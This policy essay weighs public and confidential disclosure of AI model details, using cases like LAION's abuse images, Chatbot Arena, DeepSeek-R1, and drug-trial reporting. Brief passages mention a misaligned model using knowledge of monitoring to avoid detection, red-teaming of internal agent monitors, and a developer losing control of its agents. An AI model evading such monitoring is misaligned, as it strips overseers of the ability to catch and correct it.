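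According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), AI researcher Alex Champandard was looking at the dataset on Hugging Face when he found a link whose Spanish caption seemed to describe child exploitation. He tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which researches online abuse. Thiel took links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers did not view the abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view them, confirmed matches. Thiel then looked for similar images nearby in the dataset.

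*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published in December 2023, reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a LAION dataset, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset.

An official with only a technical file would probably have missed this, because the file would have contained a responsible-sounding description of LAION's filters. An authority with the links could have run Thiel's search, perhaps more easily than he could, because the law can permit officials to handle such images. But it might not have had a reason to look. Champandard gave Thiel a reason because he could browse the dataset, which he could not have done with OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data.

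Openness did not make the discovery quick, though. A user had reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that LAION had removed it.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford's report, after comparing the dataset with fingerprints from Thiel and more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds and removes abuse images. LAION did not have to open any of the links because it had computed fingerprints for the dataset's images in 2023, after a study of how attackers might insert false samples.

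Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might reveal private information about children, though the images were not illegal. LAION could confirm only some of the reports but removed all the matching links as a precaution.

LAION took its total as evidence that the dataset had never contained many thousands of links to abuse images. However, in Thiel's report, he called his own count a significant undercount, partly because the lists of known images are incomplete. LAION's search used the same Canadian information and Thiel's own fingerprints, so it was not an independent check on his count and could not have found an abuse image missing from all those lists.

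The case also shows that openness can do harm. LAION had been distributing links to illegal images, and copies of the old dataset remained in circulation. Anyone with a copy could compare it with a cleaned version to find the removed links, so LAION removed about 65 million links in total to make the illegal ones hard to pick out. LAION also complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from the press one day before publication, and said that earlier notice would have let it act sooner. Thiel came to think that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, though he saw a possible case for keeping research copies. Researchers now have to state their affiliation to get Re-LAION-5B.

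### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. By 2025 developers, journalists and academics were treating its leaderboard as a standard measure of quality. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the leaderboard itself, using records of about 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers.

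"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions were equally good, and each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points above the true one.

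Google's and OpenAI's models had also each received about a fifth of the visitors' requests and votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. This gave large developers more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model may therefore rank highly partly because it has learned what Arena visitors like.

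The researchers had a stake in the rankings because several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models. They became suspicious when one of these models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. But being competitors also helped them investigate. They learned about the private testing from the Arena's organisers, had data that the organisers had given to Cohere, and submitted private versions of their own to measure the advantage. Someone with only the published rankings could not have done all this. Their paper also acknowledges the organisers' hard work and suggests that some of the problems built up gradually.

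The AI Office could have asked Meta how many versions it had tested and what each had scored. That would have been quicker than analysing 2 million contests, but an official would first have had to suspect that the number of versions mattered. The Office's powers over model developers also do not extend to the leaderboard's organisers, who had written its rules. Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every submitted score and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time.

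### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. *Nature* published a revised version on 17 September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to have gone through peer review. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The published paper still describes the model in human terms in places, such as when it presents an "aha moment" in which the model stops and reconsiders its answer.

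The referees also considered whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. The supplement says that DeepSeek built R1 from a base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

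Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely certain that DeepSeek's denial was true. He was fairly confident, though, because other laboratories' results with the method suggested that it worked well enough without copied examples. Outsiders could check whether the denial was plausible because DeepSeek had published its method, but they could not check it directly without the training data, which DeepSeek had not published.

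The paper describes that method in far more detail than the 400 words or so that the EU's Model Documentation Form allows for the whole training process. In the reinforcement learning stage, for example, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The training then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

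An early version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. Suppose four were correct and earned 1, and the other twelve earned 0. The mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, each correct answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The paper also gives the learning rate, the number of training steps and other settings that a laboratory would need to try this itself. The supplement describes attempts that failed. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

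Even after the review, the origins of the training data remain unclear and the safety tests limited, according to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post about a critical commentary on the paper. The review also came too late to affect the release, as people had already downloaded R1 millions of times.

A journal referee and an official reviewing a technical file both read a developer's account in confidence, ask questions and decide whether the answers are good enough. The official has more power, because a developer can't withdraw from the AI Act the way it can withdraw a paper from a journal. *Nature* published a file on the review alongside DeepSeek's paper, so readers can judge the referees as well as the developer. The Commission has not published the answers to its August 2026 questions. *Nature*'s editorial *Bring us your LLMs* (2025) invited other developers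 to submit their models to peer review.

### The cost of repeating a training run

Most outsiders could not reproduce a frontier model even if every detail were published, because they could not afford the training run. DeepSeek reported in its supplement that turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A laboratory with 64 such chips would need more than three months to repeat this step. The base model had cost about $6 million, and R1 was cheap compared with its American rivals.

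A model at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost much more. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, computing alone would cost about $140 million at the same rental price. Very few universities could spend that much to check one company's claim.

The cost of training is a good argument against expecting full reproduction, but it applies equally to confidential disclosure. The AI Office could not repeat a $140 million training run, even with a perfect technical file. A rich rival with the details could, but it might prefer to spend the money on its own next model, and it would have little reason to publish what it learned.

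Smaller reproductions are affordable. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A run of 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of SB 53's threshold, would cost about $14,000 on the same assumptions. If OpenAI had published its method and data, a university could have trained a series of models up to that size and checked whether their losses followed the same kind of curve, though it would still have had to trust OpenAI about GPT-4's loss. Laboratories can also apply a published training method to a model they already have, as they did with R1's method. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a public test for much less than the cost of training.

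The argument about cost barely applies to the other kinds of checking, because none of them required repeating a frontier training run. Champandard only had to read a caption. Thiel and Human Rights Watch searched a dataset. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mostly analysed records of votes, though it also involved training some models. A longer system card would not have been enough for this work, which relied on material that developers of closed models normally withhold or that researchers could get only as participants.

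Judging a regulator's testing takes the least computing and need not expose a developer's secrets. If the AI Office announced that a model had passed its tests, outsiders would want to know how the office chose the questions, how many times it ran them, which version of the model it tested and whether it left out any results. The office could publish most of this without revealing the model's architecture or training data. It might have to keep the questions secret until it retired the test, because developers could otherwise train on them.

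## Reasons for keeping model details confidential

Keeping test questions secret keeps the test reliable, but the more familiar arguments for confidentiality are about harm. Publication might damage a developer's business, help attackers, make companies less frank with officials, expose them to lawsuits or speed up a race between them. Most of these arguments apply only to publication, so a developer could accept them all and still have no reason to withhold a file from the AI Office, whose officials must keep it secret.

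### Competition

OpenAI cited competition as one reason for withholding details of GPT-4. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) sets out the economic reasoning behind such claims. A company that expects rivals to copy its method and take some of its customers will invest less.

The argument that secrecy prevents free-riding fits AI training well, because much of the cost goes to experiments that fail, while a description of the one that worked may take only a few pages. Other laboratories quickly built on the method that DeepSeek published for R1. Economists would call this free-riding, though Merton would have considered it a normal part of science. DeepSeek presumably expected to gain more than it lost by publishing. A company that keeps its method secret may have good reasons to expect the opposite.

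However, secrecy gives incomplete protection. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a researcher can leave one developer for another. She cannot legally take documents or reveal trade secrets, but she will remember which approaches failed. Rivals can also test a model through its public interface or train their own models on its answers, though the terms of service may forbid this. University researchers and journalists seldom have comparable access to former employees or the money for large-scale testing, so secrecy withholds more from them than from the developer's competitors.

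Many details also lose commercial value with age. GPT-4's parameter count would have been useful to a rival in March 2023 but is of little use in December 2026. A rule that made developers publish such facts after two years would do them little commercial harm. Scientists and historians of the field could still use the facts, but they would be too old to help a customer choose a current model. Some secrets stay valuable longer, such as a good procedure for cleaning data, which a developer can reuse for its next model.

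Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers lose little or nothing by publishing what their competitors already know. But outsiders cannot easily tell what competitors know, and a developer has an incentive to claim that its competitors know nothing. It is also unclear to what extent secrecy protects investment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that economists have careful accounts of the reasons for patents and copyright but no equally robust account of trade secrecy.

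Competition is a convincing reason to keep recent training methods and the choice and mixture of data confidential. It is a weak reason to withhold energy use and evaluation protocols, since a rival cannot build a better model from knowing how many times a developer ran a test.

### Security

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes a trade-off between openness, which allows accountability and collaboration, and secrecy, which protects against people who would use the information to cause harm. The trade-off is sharper for some model details than for others.

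Publishing some model details would help attackers. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators write difficult questions with correct answers, and a full set of those answers could serve as a tutorial. A list of the dangerous papers a developer removed from its training data would show a weapon-maker what to read. A description of where the developer stores a model's weights, and who can access them, would help someone steal them.

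Information about how much energy training used, or about the rules for grading a test, seems hard to misuse. Data sources need slightly more care, because someone who knows which websites a developer scrapes could plant malicious text on them. But an attacker can already guess that a developer scrapes the largest public sites.

Harmless and dangerous details often appear in the same document, but a developer can separate them. It could report that it asked 200 questions about pathogens, that two specialists graded each answer and that the model got 61% right, without publishing the questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between training that shapes a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. A general description of the training will rarely reveal a specific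 weakness, but a description of the monitoring system might reveal one that human attackers or a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could use to avoid detection.

Computer security specialists have long distrusted systems that are safe only while their design stays secret. Bommasani and colleagues apply this lesson to AI. They favor publishing general information about risks, and disclosing a specific vulnerability only after warning the people who can fix it. This works well for ordinary software, where a company can usually repair the flaw before publication, but less well for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them.

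Companies can improve security by disclosing details to a few trusted experts without publishing them. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Security is therefore a good reason to choose outside readers carefully, but a poor reason to exclude them all.

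### Candour

A company may tell an authority more if it knows the authority will keep the information confidential. Staff who write for the public have to consider press coverage, and may leave out near misses or doubts about a test. Charnock and colleagues note that confidential reviews can make developers less averse to scrutiny and more open with reviewers. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to disclose what it finds. Some problems might then go undiscovered even within the company.

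Aviation has a working example of confidential reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The promise of confidentiality comes with several conditions:

- NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish the people who file them.
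- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
- The FAA may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.
- A pilot who broke a rule inadvertently can usually avoid a penalty if she reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.

NASA then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database without identifying the reporters. European AI supervision has so far done almost the opposite, since the public knows which companies the Commission questioned about incidents but not what they answered.

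AI developers lack the protection that pilots have when they report incidents. The AI Office receives developers' incident reports and can also fine them. In California, the state's complaint against OpenAI included what the company had told the attorney general about losing control of its agents, which has probably made other developers' lawyers warier of such disclosures. Removing names from reports would also help less in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a report's source would be easier to guess.

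The aviation system does not prove that confidentiality makes people candid, because a large number of reports does not show how many mistakes people still hide or what they would have written under their own names. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even compulsory reporting can miss many cases, as it has with reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works better when the reporter and the authority both want to reduce the risk, or when the reporter receives some protection.

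Candour matters most for near misses, doubts and difficult judgements, because officials may not know to ask about them. It matters much less for a parameter count, since legislators can require a company to report the number and penalise a false answer, even if the company is uncomfortable sharing it.

### Lawsuits and constitutional claims

Hiding its sources can help a developer that trained on pirated books avoid liability, but that benefit to the developer is not by itself a benefit to the public. If the developer owes an author $3,000 and she never finds out, secrecy has only shifted the $3,000 loss from the developer to her.

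Confidentiality can also make breaking the law profitable. Suppose a licence for a collection of books costs $20 million, and copying the books without permission would lead to $100 million in damages if the owners found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected damages are $10 million, so copying is cheaper than buying the licence. If a published list of training data raised the chance to 50%, the expected damages would be $50 million and the licence would be cheaper.

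Confidentiality can also serve the public interest. Meritless lawsuits waste money, and uncertainty about copyright law may deter companies from training that courts would later find lawful. But legislators could address these problems directly by clarifying the law or limiting damages, without hiding the facts from people with good claims.

Bommasani and colleagues recount that litigation eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew and concealed about their products, but only after devastating damage to public health. They argue that AI developers with sound safety practices could reduce their legal exposure by publishing those practices and letting others verify them. That is plausible for safety, but publishing would not help a developer that lacks a licence.

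American developers can also object on constitutional grounds, as xAI did when it challenged AB 2013. The objection that the state is taking a trade secret is stronger against publication than against confidential filing, because a secret can keep its value in a regulator's files but loses it once published. Developers can also object that disclosure rules compel speech. Bommasani and colleagues read the precedents as more favourable to a rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. Training compute would probably pass that test more easily than an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

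If a court accepted either objection, it would limit what a legislature can require without finding that publication harms the public.

### Racing

News about a rival's progress may cause a developer to hurry and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of this argument. In its model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by being less careful. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

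The result depends on what the teams know, how much each dislikes losing and how widely their capabilities vary. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry, wide range of capabilities | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivalry, narrow range of capabilities | 50% | 78% | 67% |

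The first row uses the paper's maximum enmity of 1, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 2. The second uses an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 0.5. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but developers usually have some idea of their own capability, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison. They show that learning about a rival increases risk in one row and reduces it in the other.

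In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain that rivals who discover they are close may cut safety to get ahead, while rivals who discover they are far apart may compete less. To illustrate the effect of ignorance, they quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In their model, where luck also affects who wins, they find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless a small lead almost decides the race.

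Secrecy can also prevent rivals from slowing down together, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged them to do in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each race or hold back while safety research advances at a steady speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of

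L × (1 − g)

before its rival responds. With g at 0.5, a firm that hides its work for a year gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed development. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint whatever they know about each other. When it is high enough, they can sustain it even with long delays. In between, restraint is possible only if the delay is short. A confidential file at the AI Office would not shorten it, because the rival has to learn something. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could track progress, but they too would have to report at least a general finding to others.

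There is less evidence from real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a later setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but that result was less robust and depended on the player's own previous move. All the players could see what their opponents did, so the experiment did not test whether secrecy would have made them safer.

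The racing argument applies to only a few details, mainly unreleased capabilities, planned training runs and the computing power a company devotes to its own research. It does not justify hiding the training data of a model already on sale.

### Disclosure about models used inside companies

Developers increasingly use their own models to write training code, produce training data and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues call a model used this way "internally deployed", even if customers can also use it. They propose four categories of disclosures and weigh the risks of each.

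| Category | Examples | Main risks | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing power | Reveals strategy; may speed up rivals | A short delay; approximate figures; sensitive compute data only for regulators or trusted outsiders |
| Usage | Tasks; how long a model works without human direction; human review of its changes | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | A general public summary, with details in confidence |
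| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards | Helps attackers; reveals weak safeguards | Redacted public accounts; secure transfer of the details |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents | Damages reputation; discourages self-examination | A general public summary; confidential reviews |

The developer would publish a high-level report, redacting details that are still too sensitive, and give fuller information to regulators or trusted evaluators. It would report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change in how it uses its models. Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they consider useful and fairly easy to answer. What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how will it respond? How far do its internal models exceed its public ones? What safeguards does it use? How much of the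 change to its training systems do human experts review?

This division of the information is sensible, but for now developers decide what goes into the public version. Two of the risks in the table, criticism and damage to reputation, are reasons for secrecy that serve the developer's own interests, much like avoiding a lawsuit. If a developer lets models change its training code without review, the public has as much reason to want to know about it as the developer has to fear publicity.

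Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the internal models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement in a confidential report harms the company only if someone learns the truth.

### Risks of leaving secrets with an authority

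Regulators that collect valuable confidential information become targets for theft. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper treat as legitimate developers' fear that this information could leak through security breaches or public access laws. Hackers have already breached other regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its filing system, and later accused traders of making more than $4 million from unpublished company results. In January 2021, the European Medicines Agency reported that hackers had leaked stolen documents about covid-19 medicines and vaccines.

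The risk of a breach grows with the number of copies. If four authorities each held the same file and had an independent 2% chance of a breach every year, the chance of at least one breach in five years would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Authorities can reduce the risk by collecting less, deleting files after use or, as Gauci proposes, examining sensitive material in secure facilities. The EU leaves technical documentation with the developer until officials request it, which also helps but makes routine checking harder.

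Regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a slower danger. It can happen without bribery when an authority relies on companies to explain their technology, supply its data and train the specialists it later hires, until its officials see most problems as the companies do. AI regulators are especially exposed because it is hard to know what to ask for when, as *An Economy of AI Agents* points out, governments do not yet know whether and how to regulate the technology. The paper also warns that AI firms may have considerable room to manipulate what they share.

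The Boeing 737 MAX shows that relying on a company for information can fail even in an industry with a good confidential reporting system. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Most pilots learned of it only after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people. If they had known about the software earlier, they might have asked what it would do if a sensor failed. In 2020 the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, which had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees.

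A regulator depends less on companies when outsiders know enough to question its conclusions. But publishing everything would not eliminate regulatory capture, and it would give away information that thieves would otherwise have to steal. The best candidates for publication are therefore details that help outsiders check a claim but offer little to attackers or competitors. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the commercial value of a detail usually falls as the model ages.

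| Model detail | Misuse value | Commercial value | Value for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and energy | Very low | Low to medium | Medium: shows which legal duties apply and allows rough consistency checks |
| Architecture and parameter count | Low | Medium | Medium: helps to explain a model's costs and weaknesses |
| Names of data sources | Low | Medium | High: supports copyright, privacy and benchmark checks |
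| Exact data mixture and filters | Low, except for lists of dangerous material | High | High: helps to explain what a model can and cannot do |
| Full training method | Medium: could help others build a dangerous model | High | High: necessary for reproduction |
| Evaluation protocol and complete scores | Very low | Low | Very high: shows what a safety claim rests on |
| Content of dangerous-capability tests | High | Low | High, but mainly for specialists |
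| Workings of safeguards, and known ways around them | High, at least until fixed | Low to medium | High for experts who can test them |
| Security arrangements for model weights | High | Low | Medium: shows whether protection is adequate |
| Capabilities and compute plans of unreleased models | Medium | High | High: allows a warning before release |

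## Evidence from medicines, pesticides and bank supervision

Medicines agencies, pesticide regulators and bank supervisors have received confidential files from companies for decades. In each field, some of these files later became public, often after years of argument, so researchers can compare what officials knew with what the public believed at the time.

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

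A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It sets its methods and main outcome in advance and later gives the FDA the results, including raw data. The FDA's statisticians then check the analysis. Doctors mostly read about the same trials in journals, where companies and editors have far more freedom to choose what appears.

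*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had posted its reviews of the four newest drugs on its website. For the other eight, the researchers used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

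| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in published articles (48 of 51) appeared positive. Eleven of the articles highlighted a favourable result that was not the main outcome the company had named in advance, and nine of those eleven left out the disappointing main result.

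To find out how far this exaggerated the drugs' benefit, Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each trial:

g = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect size (g) was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If patients' results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug does better than one on placebo about 59% of the time when g is 0.31 and about 61% of the time when it is 0.41, compared with 50% for a useless drug. The exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another, so it could also have misled a doctor choosing between them.

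The FDA used the right numbers to decide which drugs to approve, so confidential review worked for that purpose. Doctors and patients, however, made their own decisions with worse information. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

Reporting later improved. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By their count, the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the average effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. In the meantime, journals and legislators had begun to require companies to register trials publicly and report results. The 2022 sample is small, though, and one drug, vilazodone, accounts for much of the remaining problem. Of the seven vilazodone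 trials in the FDA's files, journals published both positive ones and none of the five negative ones.

An article that reports a trial's negative result can still mislead someone who reads only the abstract. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combined the older and newer trials and found 15 negative trials whose articles reported the main result as negative. Five of these articles still presented the treatment as effective in the abstract.

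This is good evidence that a regulator's file can be more reliable than the public record. But the FDA's file was reliable largely because companies had to name their trials and main outcomes before they knew the results. The AI Act does not require developers to register evaluations before running them, so a developer could omit the same unfavourable runs from both its published report and the file it gives the AI Office.

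### Four years to open the Tamiflu reports

In the mid-2000s, governments began stockpiling oseltamivir, an influenza drug that Roche sells as Tamiflu, because they feared a pandemic. They expected it to halve hospital admissions and reduce complications such as pneumonia. Much of that expectation came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten of Roche's trials. Roche had paid for the analysis and employed some of its authors.

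In 2009 the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence, was updating its favourable review of the drug when a reader pointed out that only two of the ten trials had been published in full. According to *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014), the reviewers asked for the data from the others, but the researchers who wrote the 2003 article did not have them and referred the reviewers to Roche. Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the agreement itself secret, so they refused to sign.

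In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full study reports "within the coming days". A full clinical study report contains the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and detailed results, and can run to thousands of pages. Roche then released 3,195 pages, which did not include a complete report. Over the next two years it gave several reasons for withholding the rest. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) lists these reasons with the authors' replies. Roche questioned the reviewers' independence and told them they already had all they needed. In April 2011 it wrote that it is "the role of Global Regulatory Authorities to review detailed information". AI developers could argue today that reviewing the details of their models is likewise the role of regulators.

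The regulators had seen different information. The FDA had the full reports, reran analyses and concluded that the benefits were modest. It required the drug's label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, and in 2000 it told Roche that an advertising claim to the contrary was false or misleading. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had only partial reports and accepted that the drug reduced complications. It lacked the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never expressly asked for them.

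The drug's label made the FDA's conclusion public, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept recommending the drug for the benefit that the FDA had found unproven. Without the reports, an outsider could not easily tell which agency was right. According to Doshi and colleagues, the FDA never challenged the CDC's stronger claims.

A freedom of information request to the EMA in 2011 produced more than 20,000 pages, but 15 of the 16 reports were incomplete. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, began publishing the reviewers' correspondence with Roche and the agencies. In April 2013 Roche offered access to all 74 of its trials in stages, after editing the reports to protect patients and its own legitimate commercial interests (Cohen 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). By the end of that year, after nearly four years, the reviewers had full reports from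 Roche and from GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of a similar drug. They published all 107 reports, about 150,000 pages, alongside their review so that anyone who disagreed could redo the analysis (Jefferson, Doshi and Heneghan 2014, *Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza*).

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) was much less favourable than the 2003 article. The review found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. Fewer cases of pneumonia were reported, but no trial had defined pneumonia, so the reviewers did not trust that result. The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 treated adults and vomiting in about one in 22.

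The argument continued after publication. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015) reanalysed individual patient data from nine trials and reported that 0.6% of infected patients on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. The foundation that paid for this work had received money from Roche, but the disagreement also has a scientific cause. Cochrane had counted everyone who received treatment, including people who turned out not to have influenza. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* objects that this dilutes the effect, since an influenza drug should only help people with influenza. However, the trials identified infected patients partly by their antibodies, and Cochrane found that treated patients were less likely to show a clear rise in antibodies. If the drug suppresses that rise, some treated patients would be wrongly excluded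 from the infected group, and the treated and placebo patients who remained would no longer be comparable.

The World Health Organization (WHO) later partly agreed with the sceptics. In 2017, according to the WHO's Essential Medicines List, its experts found that the drug did less to prevent hospital admissions and deaths than they had previously thought. They moved it from the core list to the complementary list and limited its use to critically ill hospital patients. WHO still conditionally recommends it for severe influenza.

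Regulators have a fair reply to the reviewers. In *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), from the EMA and three national agencies, agree that trial data should not count as commercially confidential. But they point out that independent researchers may also have a career or an old position to defend, and that "ego trumps money" more often than not. Someone who analyses the same data in twenty ways will probably find something alarming by chance, and patients might then stop taking a useful drug. They suggest asking researchers for an analysis plan before giving them the data. The same requirement would suit AI evaluation records, because a critic could search thousands of test answers for the few worst.

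The EMA's missing reports are the most worrying detail for AI, because the AI Office also has to ask for a developer's technical file. Officials are unlikely to request a record they do not know exists.

### How Europe came to publish trial reports

The EMA changed its practice during the Tamiflu dispute. In 2010 it said it intended to make study reports public once it had decided on a drug. Its clinical data publication policy, Policy 0070, went further by promising to publish data without waiting for a request. Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access* reported that the policy applied to nearly all trial data in applications submitted after 1 January 2015.

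The company proposes redactions and must explain why each passage is commercially confidential, but the EMA makes the final decision. Under the current procedure, the agency has 120 days from its scientific committee's opinion on the drug to publish the redacted reports (Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products*).

The EMA ran short of staff to publish clinical data when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It suspended its publication policy in 2018, later making an exception for covid-19 products, and resumed in September 2023 with drugs containing new active substances. Quigley (2024), in *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) relaunch*, said the next step would cover all new applications, including failed and withdrawn ones, and major extensions of a drug's use, but not generics or close copies of biological medicines.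 That wider scope has applied since April 2025, according to Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant who advises companies on the policy. An AI regulator that promised to publish redacted files would need people to read them first, and the AI Office has had difficulty recruiting.

Companies went to court to stop the EMA from releasing study reports. One was PTC Therapeutics, which made Translarna, a treatment for a rare muscle-wasting disease. When another company asked for the study report on Translarna, the EMA agreed to release it with some passages removed, including batch numbers, details of a laboratory method and dates that might identify patients. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential.

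The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* on 22 January 2020, against the advice of its Advocate General. An EU body may sometimes presume that a type of document is confidential, but it does not have to. If it examines the document instead, the company must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. PTC had objected to the release of the report as a whole without showing that particular passages would cause such harm.

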